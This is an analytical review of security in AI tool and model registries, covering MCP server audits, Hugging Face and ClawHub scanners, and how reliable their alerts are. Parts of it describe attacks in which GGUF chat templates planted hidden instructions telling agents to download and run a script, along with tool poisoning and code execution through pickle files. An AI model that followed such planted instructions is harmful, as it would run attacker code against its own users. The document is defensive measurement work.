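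TrendAI concludes that popularity, activity and badges are not reliable signs of security. In its examples, even well-known servers had serious flaws. One individual developer, some of whose servers had up to 1,000 stars, had 87 issues across six servers. One of these issues, in a server with more than 100 stars, allowed arbitrary code to run. A commercial vendor of database connectors had 77 issues across seven servers. The study ends by promoting TrendAI's products for monitoring agents' traffic. Its conclusion that free signals are unreliable helps to sell those products, which is a good reason to check how it calculated the averages.

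### What the flat averages can hide

TrendAI does not say directly which servers its averages include. It describes the star tiers as a grouping of "servers affected by security issues", which suggests that it left out servers with no issues. Leaving them out would raise the overall average from 0.5 issues per server (4,982 issues across all 9,695 servers in the study) to 2.2 (the same issues across the 2,259 affected servers).

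If the averages cover only affected servers, they are weak evidence of whether popular servers are safer, because the average across all servers also depends on the share affected. For example, if 100 of 1,000 popular servers and 400 of 1,000 obscure ones have issues, and affected servers in both groups average 2.2 issues each, the groups look identical on TrendAI's measure. Yet the popular group has 220 issues and the obscure group has 880. TrendAI does not report the share of servers affected in each tier, which is needed to rule this out.

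An average over affected servers also has little room to vary. TrendAI removed servers that had no issue besides missing authentication, so every affected server has at least one other issue. The average number of these other issues is only 1.3, so even a tier of unusually careful developers couldn't fall far below the rest. If the averages cover all 9,695 servers, neither objection applies and the result is much stronger evidence against the many-eyes argument.

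The quality of the underlying audit is a separate problem. *Hunt Them All* describes the audit, which Oliveira and Fiser carried out for TrendAI on about 19,000 repositories. An AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities, and the same model then removed obvious mistakes, leaving just over 15,000. The researchers gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to an agent running on a different model, which kept 438. They reviewed those 438 themselves and judged 93 exploitable, or about 4% of the sample.

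That standard was strict. In more than half of the 438 cases, the reviewers decided the agent had ignored the context, for example by reporting that an attacker could write to a database when the server already allowed its users to. Oliveira and Fiser accept that some of these rejected findings might still be exploitable, and they didn't check the 1,849 findings that the second agent discarded. They estimate that between 600 and 1,650 of the repositories contain exploitable vulnerabilities. To get their central figure of 770, they applied the 4% rate to 19,000 repositories, although 4% is a rate per finding. Applying it to 15,000 findings gives about 610 vulnerabilities.

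TrendAI calls the issues in its 2,259 servers "confirmed" but doesn't say which stage of the audit they came from. They cannot all have passed the manual review that Oliveira and Fiser describe, which approved only 93. False alarms can conceal a real difference between popular and obscure servers. Suppose that 4% of the flagged issues are real, that false alarms are equally common in every tier, and that obscure servers have four times as many real flaws as popular ones. Obscure servers would then average only about 5% more flagged issues per server. The problem extends beyond TrendAI. Schipper notes in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (2026) that existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky in the MCPZoo study, whose researchers judged the alerts unreliable.

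Using one method for every server also doesn't remove the effect of code size. If popular servers have more code but the same number of flaws, they have fewer flaws per line, which might suggest that scrutiny helps. The total matters to someone deciding whether to install a server, but the rate per line is at least as relevant to testing the many-eyes argument.

### How many eyes a star represents

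GitHub stars may be a very poor measure of how many people have examined a server. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, gathered 1,899 open-source servers and excluded those with fewer than ten stars as "toy" projects, which left 583. Even in this more popular group, the median server had only two contributors and two issues, GitHub's term for bug reports and requests, opened by users. The median number of stars was about 39, and TrendAI's top tier starts at 50, so many servers in that tier could have had few or no outside reviewers.

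The projects looked healthy in other ways. They had a median of 5.5 commits a week, against 2.5 in an earlier study of general open-source software, and their developers repaired broken builds quickly. But frequent changes also mean more new code to review, and a project with two contributors has at most one regular developer besides the author to review it.

Hasan and colleagues ran a general-purpose code scanner on all 583 servers and found 277 vulnerabilities in 42 of them, or 7.2%. Half of the affected servers had exposed credentials such as passwords or access keys. Size mattered, since all five servers with more than five vulnerabilities each were existing applications to which developers had added MCP as a feature.

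The researchers also tried a scanner designed for MCP on a random sample of 83 servers. It worked on 73 and found possible tool poisoning (harmful instructions in a tool's description) in four of them, or 5.5%. With so few cases, the true rate among the 583 servers could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. Neither test included the 1,316 servers with fewer than ten stars, so the study cannot show whether obscure servers are worse.

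Who maintains a server may matter more than how many stars it has. The general scanner found no vulnerabilities in the 61 official servers, which companies generally publish for their own products. If the 42 affected servers had been spread at random among the 583, the chance of finding none in the official group would have been under 1%. Companies may pay staff to review their code, but Hasan and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The vendor with 77 issues in TrendAI's study is a reason not to rely on it.

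Stars are a poor guide to a server's safety, but people understandably fall back on them because they often have little else to go on. In *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) found that registries lacked a proper process for vetting submissions. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reported that the security company OX had found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 indexed servers.

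Well-starred servers had more users than most and still had serious flaws, which is also evidence against the many-eyes argument where it should be strongest. This doesn't prove that scrutiny fails when it happens, because neither TrendAI nor Hasan and colleagues recorded how many people had reviewed each server's code. A better test would compare servers that had a documented outside review with unreviewed servers of similar size and age.

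### Flaws that servers have in common

Some mistakes are so common that a server's popularity could hardly indicate whether it is safe. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used internet search tools to find 28,715 possible servers and confirmed that 7,973 were live, as reported in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. Of the live servers, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without authentication, 29% used fixed keys or tokens, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to their accounts.

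Zhou and colleagues were able to test 119 of the 2,428 OAuth servers from start to finish. They found 325 flaws in total. Every server had at least one, so choosing among the 119 by stars could not have turned up a flawless server. The researchers didn't compare servers by popularity. The sample also isn't representative, because it left out servers that required manual registration and 316 with strict company access controls, which may well be safer.

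The history of the MCP standard probably explains part of this. The first version, released in November 2024, didn't require authentication for remote servers, and the rules changed three times in the following year. Developers of popular and obscure servers had to follow the same changing rules. Of the tested servers, 96.6% had flaws in the same feature, which lets new programs register with a server automatically. TrendAI also found much the same mix of flaws across developers and blamed a general failure to check input.

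Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the servers that lacked authentication, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, addresses and phone numbers. Its owner had meant it for internal use, so it had no outside community of users who might have noticed the mistake.

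## What scans of whole registries cover and find

Automatic scanning is the kind of scrutiny most likely to reach little-used models and agent tools. How much it helps depends on which files the scanner can read and what it checks them for.

### The checks on Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses several scanners, most of them from security companies. The most general is ClamAV, an antivirus program that looks for known malware. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company runs every file in a repository through ClamAV, and each commit triggers a scan. Cisco supplies this service and has adapted ClamAV to AI model files. Hugging Face also checks for leaked secrets and for suspicious code in pickle files, a risky format that many older models use. It also shows results from VirusTotal and the security companies Protect AI and JFrog.

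| Check | Supplier | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scan | Cisco (ClamAV) | Known malware in any file |
| Pickle scan | Hugging Face | Suspicious functions that a pickle file would import |
| Secrets scan | Hugging Face | Passwords and access keys left in files |
| Guardian | Protect AI | Code hidden in several model formats |
| JFrog scanner | JFrog | Malicious code in model files |
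| VirusTotal lookup | VirusTotal | Earlier results for an identical file |

If ClamAV marks a file as unsafe, visitors to the repository see a warning. Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file, but this advice helps little if the owner uploaded it on purpose. A file has no badge if its scan is still pending or has failed, so the absence of a warning doesn't prove that the file passed.

It is also unclear whether ClamAV reads the largest files. In July 2026 the documentation mentioned no size limit. But KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German article from late November, gives a limit of 2 GB, and a user wrote in the Hugging Face forum thread *ClamAV* that the program cannot scan anything larger. A model with 9 billion weights is about 4.5 GB even at four bits per weight, so such a limit would exclude many of the conversions that people run at home.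 The other scanners might still read them.

The VirusTotal check is narrower than its announcement suggests. In *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, xcid and bquintero (2025) wrote that VirusTotal was continuously scanning more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories. Hugging Face compares each file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with VirusTotal's database, without sending the file itself. If VirusTotal has already analyzed an identical file, the earlier result appears on the page.

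Looking up a file's hash on VirusTotal works well for copies of known malware. But a new fine-tune or conversion has a new hash, so the lookup normally returns nothing unless somebody has already submitted the same file. It therefore depends on earlier attention, much as Raymond's argument does, and probably covers popular files much better than obscure ones.

### How many models the scanners reach

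Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* gives the best public figure on coverage. By 1 April 2025, about six months after its partnership with Hugging Face began, the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. The title's "4M models" are versions, about three per repository. Longpre and colleagues counted 1.88 million models on the site that August. There were fewer in April, so Protect AI had probably scanned at least 75% of repositories by then.

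Neither company appears to have published a newer total, and The Next Web (2026) was still quoting the April 2025 results in May 2026. The 1.41 million repositories in the published total equal 43% of the number on the site in November 2026. The scanner also runs on newer public uploads, so the share scanned is probably much higher.

There seems to be no published breakdown by popularity either, but the older figures give a rough minimum for the number of little-used models scanned. In August 2025 about 851,000 models had at least 200 downloads. Even if Protect AI had scanned all of them by April, roughly 560,000 of the repositories it scanned must have had fewer than 200. No group of human reviewers could have checked that many little-used models even once.

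Outside researchers contribute to these scans indirectly. Protect AI runs huntr, a program that pays people who discover new ways of hiding code in model files. The model-file program received more than 200 reports in roughly its first six months, and the company used what it learned to add tests to Guardian, which then applied them to Hugging Face's models. This is probably the best support for the many-eyes argument as it applies to little-used models, because a researcher who studies one file format can improve the check on a model that no researcher has opened, as long as a program can recognize the fault.

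### Why loading a model can run code

In principle a model file only has to store numbers, but a file saved with pickle, a standard way of saving objects in the programming language Python, also contains instructions for rebuilding an object. The program that loads the file carries out these instructions, which can call other functions on the computer. A person who loads an untrusted pickle file may therefore run a stranger's code before using the model.

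Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, sorted 15 model formats by their risk of code injection. They judged pickle and four similar formats insecure. They rated four formats from the TensorFlow and Keras libraries partly vulnerable, because these allow custom operations that can include code. They considered the remaining six, including Safetensors and GGUF, safe. A Safetensors file holds only numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so the loading program has nothing to execute. GGUF files contain more, but they limit the model to operations built into the loading program.

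Safe formats don't remove the need for code. A model with a new design needs a program that specifies how to combine its weights, and the publisher often puts this program in the model's repository as Python files. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models, includes such files. The user normally has to switch on an option that tells the loading library to trust this code (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*). Once the option is on, the code can do anything the user's other programs can do.

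*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws that bypass the safeguard against custom code in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for running image generators and similar models. Until users installed a fix, a malicious repository could run code on any machine that loaded it.

### Two searches for harmful code in models

Zhao and colleagues built MalHug, a tool that searches for malicious code in pickle-type files, Keras files and the scripts that load datasets. It extracts the code, traces how data moves through it and looks for patterns typical of attacks. The researchers ran it for more than three months at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that keeps its own mirror of Hugging Face. They found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts among 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets. Some gave an attacker remote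 control of the computer, and others stole passwords from web browsers or collected information about the system.

That is one malicious model in about 7,700. The study dates from 2024, when Hugging Face had about a quarter as many models as it does now. MalHug didn't examine GGUF files because the researchers considered the format safe.

Siddiq and colleagues analyzed about 45,000 repositories with custom code from Hugging Face, Alibaba's ModelScope and three smaller registries. Hugging Face alone had about 2.1 million models in January 2026, so these repositories can make up at most about 2% of its models. Because many repositories contain old scripts that nobody runs, the researchers first identified which Python files could execute while a model loads. They then used three general code scanners to find weaknesses and a fourth tool to find signatures of malicious programs.

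A study of five registries concluded that users rely widely on unsafe defaults and that the registries enforce security unevenly. It also examined more than 600 developer discussions and found persistent confusion about what trusting remote code allows. This matters especially for little-used models, because the option to trust remote code leaves the user to review it, and a user who doesn't understand the option will probably just accept it.

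Many of the problems that the three general scanners detect are what programmers call security smells, such as outdated encryption or an error that the code silently ignores. A smell may point to a flaw that an attacker could use, but often doesn't, and it reveals very little about whether the author meant harm.

### Five malicious repositories among 3.27 million

In November 2026 a security project called Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026) reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that five were malicious. All five were conversions to GGUF, the format that Zhao and colleagues had classed as safe.

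GGUF files carry a chat template, a small program that formats a conversation as input for the model. In the five malicious repositories, the templates added instructions that the user never saw. Two also contained a Windows trojan, hidden in a part of the file that programs for running models ignore. The trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. The hidden instructions told the model to begin each reply with a command, and the trojan would start only if the user ran that command.

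The other three repositories targeted AI agents. Their templates contained an instruction, addressed to any agent that could run commands, to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so what it did isn't publicly known.

Zhao and colleagues' classification was still correct by its own criteria, since none of the files ran code when a program loaded them. The attackers relied on a person or agent acting on the model's text. This makes it important that agents can use converted models, because an agent may follow an instruction that a careful person would find odd. With the ready-made commands on Hugging Face's pages, a user can make a GGUF file an agent's default model within minutes.

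Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, gives the upload dates, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the downloads for each account:

| Account | Malicious repositories | Uploaded | Downloads by 27 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| timdedid | 3 | 21 and 22 November | 482 |
| Mir2k | 2 | 22 and 24 November | 1,946 |

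Mir2k's files contained the trojan from the start, but the account added the hidden instructions only on 26 November. Malspark scanned the registry the same day, two to five days after the uploads, and published its results on 27 November. By 28 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, which by then had 2,807 downloads. A copy of one of timdedid's models was still available on 29 November from Ollama, another service for people who run models at home. KIberblick confirmed that the copy's hash matched the malicious file. Ollama's page for the copy showed 173 downloads.

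The "2400+ victims" in Malspark's title refers to downloads. Düzgün acknowledges that the number of affected users may be lower. Nobody has reported how many users ran the command or let an agent run the script.

These models were not especially obscure for the registry. One of Mir2k's uploads had 1,488 downloads within five days, while more than half of all models have fewer than 200 over their lifetime. Both accounts advertised versions without safeguards, which are in steady demand. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B, presumably so that people searching for those models later would find the account. A scan for harmful code would find nothing in an empty repository, but a person looking at the whole account might have become suspicious.

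Five repositories in 3.27 million is one in about 655,000. As a share of the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, it is one in about 45,000. Both rates are minimums, because Malspark's published tests look only for suspicious chat templates and data hidden in GGUF files. Malspark parsed 572,184 templates, which suggests that at least 2.7 million repositories had no template to test. Those repositories could have contained malicious pickle files without affecting the result.

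The two teams looked for different attacks, so the fall from one in 7,700 to one in 655,000 doesn't mean that Hugging Face became 85 times safer after 2024. Zhao and colleagues also monitored the registry for months, whereas Malspark took a snapshot of a single day, after Hugging Face had removed malicious models that others had reported.

The scan does support one part of the case for openness. Malspark examined 3.27 million repositories without permission from anyone, and no outsider could do the same with the private fine-tunes that companies keep on a closed vendor's servers. But this was a single project running a program. It succeeded because its author knew which parts of the file to check, and it didn't depend on the repositories having any users.

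### Skills and the checks on ClawHub

Skills are harder to scan than model files because a harmful skill may consist of ordinary English instructions. They also tend to have more power, since an agent usually runs them with its user's permissions. The security company Snyk (2026) reported in February that anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry of skills, without a security review.

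ClawHub was attaching risk labels to skills by 18 March, when Hu, Shang and Zhang finished collecting data on 26,502 of them for *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026). Most of the labels came from VirusTotal's scanner or from a language model that judged each skill. The number of skills with neither a safe nor a suspicious label stayed large. Hu and colleagues don't relate the missing labels to popularity, but they found that most skills had between 30 and 60 downloads and that fewer than 10% had more than 1,000.

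Several teams have tried to measure how many skills are dangerous. Hu and colleagues used ClawHub's labels. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another registry, skills.sh, using its own scanner, which combines fixed rules with language models. People then reviewed hundreds of the results. *ClawdPwned*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports an audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills against a standard list of security risks.

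The most careful of the four is Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two sites that index skills on GitHub, and they narrowed these down in three stages:

1. They searched each skill's code and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading passwords or sending data to an outside address. This left 4,287 skills.
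2. They ran all 4,287 in sealed-off environments that contained fake passwords and recorded what each skill did. Of these, 762 showed at least one warning sign.
3. Two researchers independently examined the 762. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both considered this at least probable, and they settled nine disagreements together. They ended with 157.

An earlier survey flagged 26.1% of 31,132 skills for at least one vulnerability. Liu and colleagues object that such a survey cannot distinguish malicious intent from a developer's mistake, or show that the suspicious code runs. The table compares the survey's result with those of the four later studies.

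| Study | What it counted | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk | Any security flaw | 36.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | Labeled suspicious or malicious | More than 30% |
| Earlier survey | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Snyk | At least one critical flaw | 13.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Suspicious pattern | 4.4% |
| *ClawdPwned* | Likely malicious | 1.9% |
| Snyk | Confirmed malicious | 1.9% |
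| Liu and colleagues | Suspicious behavior when run | 0.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Confirmed malicious | 0.16% |

### Risky, vulnerable and malicious

The highest rate in the table is about 230 times the lowest, mainly because the studies count different things. A risky skill can do something an attacker might misuse. For example, Snyk flagged 17.7% of ClawHub's skills because they fetch content written by strangers, which could contain instructions for the agent. But fetching web pages is often a skill's whole purpose, and Snyk accepts that its developer may have done nothing wrong. A vulnerable skill contains a mistake, such as a password its developer forgot to delete. Only a malicious skill is meant to cause harm, and intent is the hardest thing for a program to recognize.

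A skill that reads a password from the computer's settings and sends it over the internet may be logging in to a service the user asked for, or it may be stealing the password. Liu and colleagues had to run the skills and then read their code to tell the two apart. Of the 4,287 skills they first flagged, 157 (3.7%) turned out to be malicious. If a broader scanner had flagged 26.1% of their 98,380 skills and caught all 157 malicious ones, only 0.6% of the flagged skills would have been malicious.

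Models show the same gap. The 352,000 issues Protect AI reported in April 2025 affected 51,700 models, or about 3.7% of the repositories it had scanned. That is nearly 300 times the rate of malicious models that Zhao and colleagues found. Protect AI treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the model's author intended. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, it had found 3,354 that could run code, or 0.8%. The company added new kinds of test between the two counts, so the increase isn't good evidence that models became more dangerous. JFrog takes a narrower approach. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's scanner is meant to reduce false alarms, because code inside model weights is not always malicious.

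Companies that sell scanners have a reason to emphasize the larger numbers. Snyk's report has "1467 malicious payloads" in its title, but 1,467 is the number of skills with any flaw, including careless handling of passwords. Snyk's reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious. The title also puts prompt injection at 36% of skills, while the report's breakdown gives 2.6% for ClawHub.

Even the rates of confirmed malicious skills are a poor guide to the next month's uploads, because one person with a script can change the rate for a whole registry in a week. One actor was responsible for 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, mostly templated imitations of known brands. Without that actor, the share of skills confirmed as malicious would fall from 0.16% to 0.07%. Snyk attributes more than 40 skills to one ClawHub user and counts each republished copy separately. It also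 collected its data during a coordinated malware campaign on ClawHub, which probably explains part of the difference between its 1.9% and the 0.16% of Liu and colleagues.

Only Snyk's data allow a comparison with popular skills. None of the top 100 skills on skills.sh had a critical flaw, compared with 13.4% in the full sample. Snyk adjusted its scanner to avoid false alarms on widely used, legitimate skills, which would push the figure for the top 100 toward zero whether or not anyone had reviewed them, so this gap is not strong evidence that popular skills are safer. The less serious flaws are a slightly better test. Of the top 100, 9% expose the agent to strangers' content, about half the rate on ClawHub, and 5% handle passwords carelessly, compared with 7.1%. That suggests a modest advantage for popular skills, although with a sample of 100 the second difference could easily be chance.

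### What a clean result covers

A scanner can recognize a known virus, a suspicious function or an instruction to steal passwords. It is much less able to detect a problem in what a model has learned. If someone fine-tunes a model to give dangerous medical advice and publishes it as a Safetensors file, ClamAV, the pickle scan and Guardian can all correctly report that they found nothing, because the file contains billions of numbers and no code.

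Guardian comes closest to an exception, because it looks for what Protect AI calls architectural backdoors. These are hidden branches in a model's structure that change its output in certain circumstances. Guardian can find them in formats that store the structure along with the weights, including TensorFlow's. If training has put the same behavior into the weights, this check misses it because the structure looks normal.

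Most of the thousands of models tagged as "uncensored" or "abliterated" presumably contain no malware, so a malware scan has no reason to flag them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that Hugging Face took down one that its publisher had marketed for cyberattacks.

In those cases, users can at least see a warning in the tags. But a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on recipes or legal documents may weaken its safeguards without intending to, and the model's page won't show it. Someone has to load the model, ask it a range of harmful questions and read the answers to find out.

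## How reliable the scanners are

Scanners can miss malicious code they are designed to find, flag a harmless file, or stop without producing a result. The label on a model's page doesn't show how often each failure happens, so researchers have tested scanners on files whose contents they already knew.

### Three scanners on known files

In August 2026, a team at eBay tested three free scanners, ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues 2026, *Beyond F1*). They made 170 model files, all in pickle or closely related formats, and grouped them into 145 families so that renamed copies of one file would not count as separate evidence. Seventy families were malicious and 65 were harmless. The other ten were deliberately damaged files with no label, so the results below cover 135 families.

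| Scanner | Malicious families flagged | Harmless families flagged | Harmless families cleared | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 45 | 68 |
| ModelAudit | 70 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| Fickling | 60 | 50 | 0 | 25 |

Three measures summarize these results:

- Precision is the share of flagged families that really are malicious. It is 22/22, or 100%, for ModelScan and 70/130, or 54%, for ModelAudit.
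- Recall is the share of malicious families that the scanner flags. Lan and colleagues count only families on which it reached a verdict, which gives 100% for all three scanners.
- Decision coverage is the share of labeled families on which the scanner reached a verdict. It is 67/135, or 49.6%, for ModelScan, 81.5% for Fickling and 100% for ModelAudit.

The F1 in the paper's title is a common score that combines precision and recall. ModelScan's F1 is perfect because it was right every time it gave a verdict. But it gave no verdict for 48 of the 70 malicious families, and if those count as misses, its recall falls to 31%. Whether they should count depends on what users see when a scan doesn't finish, since someone who takes a missing warning as a sign of safety would have accepted all 48.

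ModelAudit caught every malicious family, but only by flagging almost all 135 families. Its precision was 54%. A program that flagged every family without opening any would have had 52% precision and the same 100% recall. Fickling flagged every family on which it reached a verdict. Adding the other two scanners to ModelAudit caught no more malicious families and cleared none of its false alarms.

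The false alarms came from harmless files that used custom instructions to rebuild their contents. ModelAudit and Fickling warn about such instructions whether or not they do any damage. Lan and colleagues count these warnings as errors because they knew the files were harmless, but they accept that a cautious company might still want to know that a file can run code.

All the specimens were synthetic, so their labels were certain, but the test doesn't show how the scanners would do on real uploads. Just over half of the labeled families were malicious, a far higher share than on any registry. The test also left out GGUF, the format of the five malicious models that Malspark found in November.

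### The same scanners on other files

The three scanners performed very differently in a second test. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran slightly different versions of them on a published set of 252 harmless and 84 malicious model files. They added PickleScan, the program Hugging Face uses for its own pickle scan. They also built a scanner called ModelShield and ran it on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, and Ali and Case checked how many of these the other scanners caught.

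| Scanner | Caught: 70 synthetic families | Caught: 84 published files | Caught: 41 Hugging Face uploads | False alarms: 252 harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 31% | 89% | 29% | 6% |
| PickleScan | Not tested | 94% | 56% | 6% |
| Fickling | 86% | 2% | 80% | 100% |
| ModelAudit | 100% | 98% | 93% | 36% |

Fickling's recall ranged from 2% to 86%, depending on the files. Ali and Case attribute its very poor result on the published set to file types it could not read. ModelScan caught most of the published files but fewer than a third of the recent uploads. This may be because scanner makers can study a published collection and improve their tools against it. A scanner's recall on one set of files is a poor guide to its recall on later uploads.

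The column for the 41 uploads is somewhat unfair to the other scanners because it includes only models that ModelShield found, and so leaves out any malicious models that ModelShield missed and another scanner would have caught. On the published set, ModelShield raised no false alarms but flagged only 47 of the 84 malicious files. It runs a model and records what the model does to the computer, and 23 of the 37 files it missed did nothing harmful when run. Most of those 23 only printed a message. A registry might reasonably want to remove such files anyway, because they show that someone has put unexpected code in a model.

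PickleScan's 56% means that it missed 18 of the 41 uploads. Hugging Face's other scanners may have caught some of these.

### Publicly known flaws on Hugging Face

In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested Hugging Face's scanners together, with the company's permission, by uploading seven malicious files and four harmless ones. Six of the malicious files exploited flaws the team had discovered in software for saving and loading models. The details had been public for several weeks, so the scanners' makers had had some time to respond.

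Hugging Face labeled four of the seven malicious files unsafe and two safe. The seventh never got a label because one of its scans stayed in the queue, even after the researchers uploaded the file again. The site also labeled two of the four harmless files unsafe. Both contained a feature that attackers can misuse, and the scanners flagged the feature without determining what it did.

None of the scanners supported the format of the two malicious files that Hugging Face labeled safe, so the label meant only that no scanner had reported a problem. Most people would take it to mean that the files had been checked. Digregorio and colleagues recommend that registries make such labels clearer.

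The overall label on Hugging Face is the most severe one that any of its scanners gives. This rule helped catch one malicious file that only Protect AI's scanner detected. It also means a false positive from one scanner can cause a harmless model to be labeled unsafe.

Eleven files are too few to estimate an error rate, and Hugging Face has since added results from VirusTotal. But the labels do affect how people feel about a model. In a survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said they would be more comfortable loading one from a registry that scans its files, though the sample was small and came partly from social media. A person considering an adapter with 30 downloads has no reviews or reputation to rely on, so a mistaken "Safe" label probably influences them more than it would for a famous model.

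### How often scanners agree

Nobody knows the correct label for every artifact on a registry, but researchers can compare what different scanners report about the same one. The largest comparison for skills comes from people at the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, who have a stake in the results, because OpenClaw runs ClawHub and Nvidia makes one of the scanners. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, in *ClawHub Security Signals*, collected the results for 67,453 skills on 31 May 2026. They covered three kinds of scanner:

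- VirusTotal looks for known malware and flagged 7.75% of the skills.
- A static analyzer, which searches code and text for risky patterns without running anything, flagged 6.57%.
- Nvidia's SkillSpector, which uses a language model to help judge a skill's instructions and the powers it asks for, flagged 48.71%.

Of the skills, 52.8% had a flag from at least one scanner, but only 468, or 0.69%, had flags from all three. Among the flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from just one scanner.

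The 0.69% overlap looks less extreme given the scanners' individual rates. The static analyzer flagged only 6.57% of skills, so the overlap could not have been higher than that. If each scanner had flagged skills at random at its own rate, all three would have flagged the same skills about 0.25% of the time. The actual overlap is nearly three times as large, which suggests the scanners' results are weakly correlated.

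Koc and colleagues also use Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of skills on which two scanners give the same result, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. VirusTotal and the static analyzer agreed on 87.4% of skills, but because each leaves more than 92% of skills unflagged, they would agree on 86.7% by chance alone. Their kappa is therefore only 0.054, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The highest kappa for any pair of scanners was 0.082.

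Koc and colleagues argue plausibly that the scanners disagree because they examine different things. A skill may contain no malware and still ask for far more access than its task requires. Their most striking comparison, however, mostly reflects missing scans. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's own review judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14, but SkillSpector had no result for the other 192. It flagged every malicious skill for which it had a result. A language model produces ClawHub's verdicts, partly from the scanners' own output, and Koc and colleagues warn readers not to treat those verdicts as the truth.

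An independent team found just as little agreement on another registry, skills.sh. *Malicious Or Not* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) covers 238,180 unique skills from three registries and GitHub, with skills.sh as the main source. Five scanners had checked the same 27,111 skills on skills.sh. At least one flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33, and 72% of the flagged skills had a flag from only one scanner. Across skills.sh and ClawHub, the share of skills flagged ranged from 3.8% to 41.9%, depending on the scanner.

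Even the share of skills that a single service flags can change quickly. In the data that Holzbauer and colleagues published in March, VirusTotal had flagged 4,421 of 12,213 ClawHub skills, or 36%. By the end of May, it had verdicts on 65,640 skills and flagged 5,225, or 8%. Either the newer skills were much cleaner, ClawHub had removed many flagged ones, or the checks had changed.

Holzbauer and colleagues also compared popular skills with the rest. At least one scanner flagged 19.3% of the skills on skills.sh. The rate was lower, at 16.2%, for skills with more than 1,000 installs, but higher, at 21.4%, for those from repositories with more than 1,000 GitHub stars. Because a second scanner confirmed so few of the flags, neither difference is much evidence about how safe the skills are.

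### How many alerts hold up

Scanners for MCP servers raise even more alarms. For their MCPZoo project, described in *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) gathered 64,611 unique servers and got more than 37,000 of them running well enough to test. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky, but they often contradicted each other. When the researchers checked a sample of alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct.

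A warning on 97% of servers would be of little use even if every alert were correct. Someone choosing between two servers would usually find a warning on both. A server with a warning is at most about 3% more likely to be risky than one picked at random (1 / 0.9689 ≈ 1.03). Only the absence of a warning could be very informative, and about 2,000 servers have no warning.

Better precision is possible. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) presents SCAN-MCP, a scanner that combines a language model with a step that traces each tool to the code behind it. The scanner reported 150 flaws in a sample of servers, and the researchers confirmed 124 (83%). They counted a report as unconfirmed if they could not get the server running to test it, so the true precision may be higher. Precision doesn't measure how many flaws the scanner missed.

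Holzbauer and colleagues reduced false alarms by checking flagged skills against the repositories that contained them. Most scanners examine a skill by itself, but the rest of its repository may show why it handles passwords. The researchers started with skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model check had rated as serious risks. They sampled 3,000 pairs, each consisting of one of these skills and a GitHub repository that contained it, and collected 2,887 of them. A language model then compared each skill with the repository's documentation and up to three of its code files.

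Only 15 of the 2,887 pairings, or 0.52%, involved a repository that looked suspicious and wasn't a security tool. The analysis cost about $24. It also reached little-known work, since 43% of the repositories with flagged skills had no stars. That is encouraging for little-used skills, because the method needs only a repository to read, not users. It cannot check skills on ClawHub, which hosts them without a repository.

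The 0.52% is a share of the flagged pairings that the researchers examined, not an estimate for all 238,180 skills. It may also be too low, because the language model read at most a few hundred lines from each repository, and a skill that fits its repository can still be harmful. Two researchers tried to check 20 repositories by hand and judged all 18 that were still online to be benign. With a sample this small, up to about 15% of such repositories could still be suspicious.

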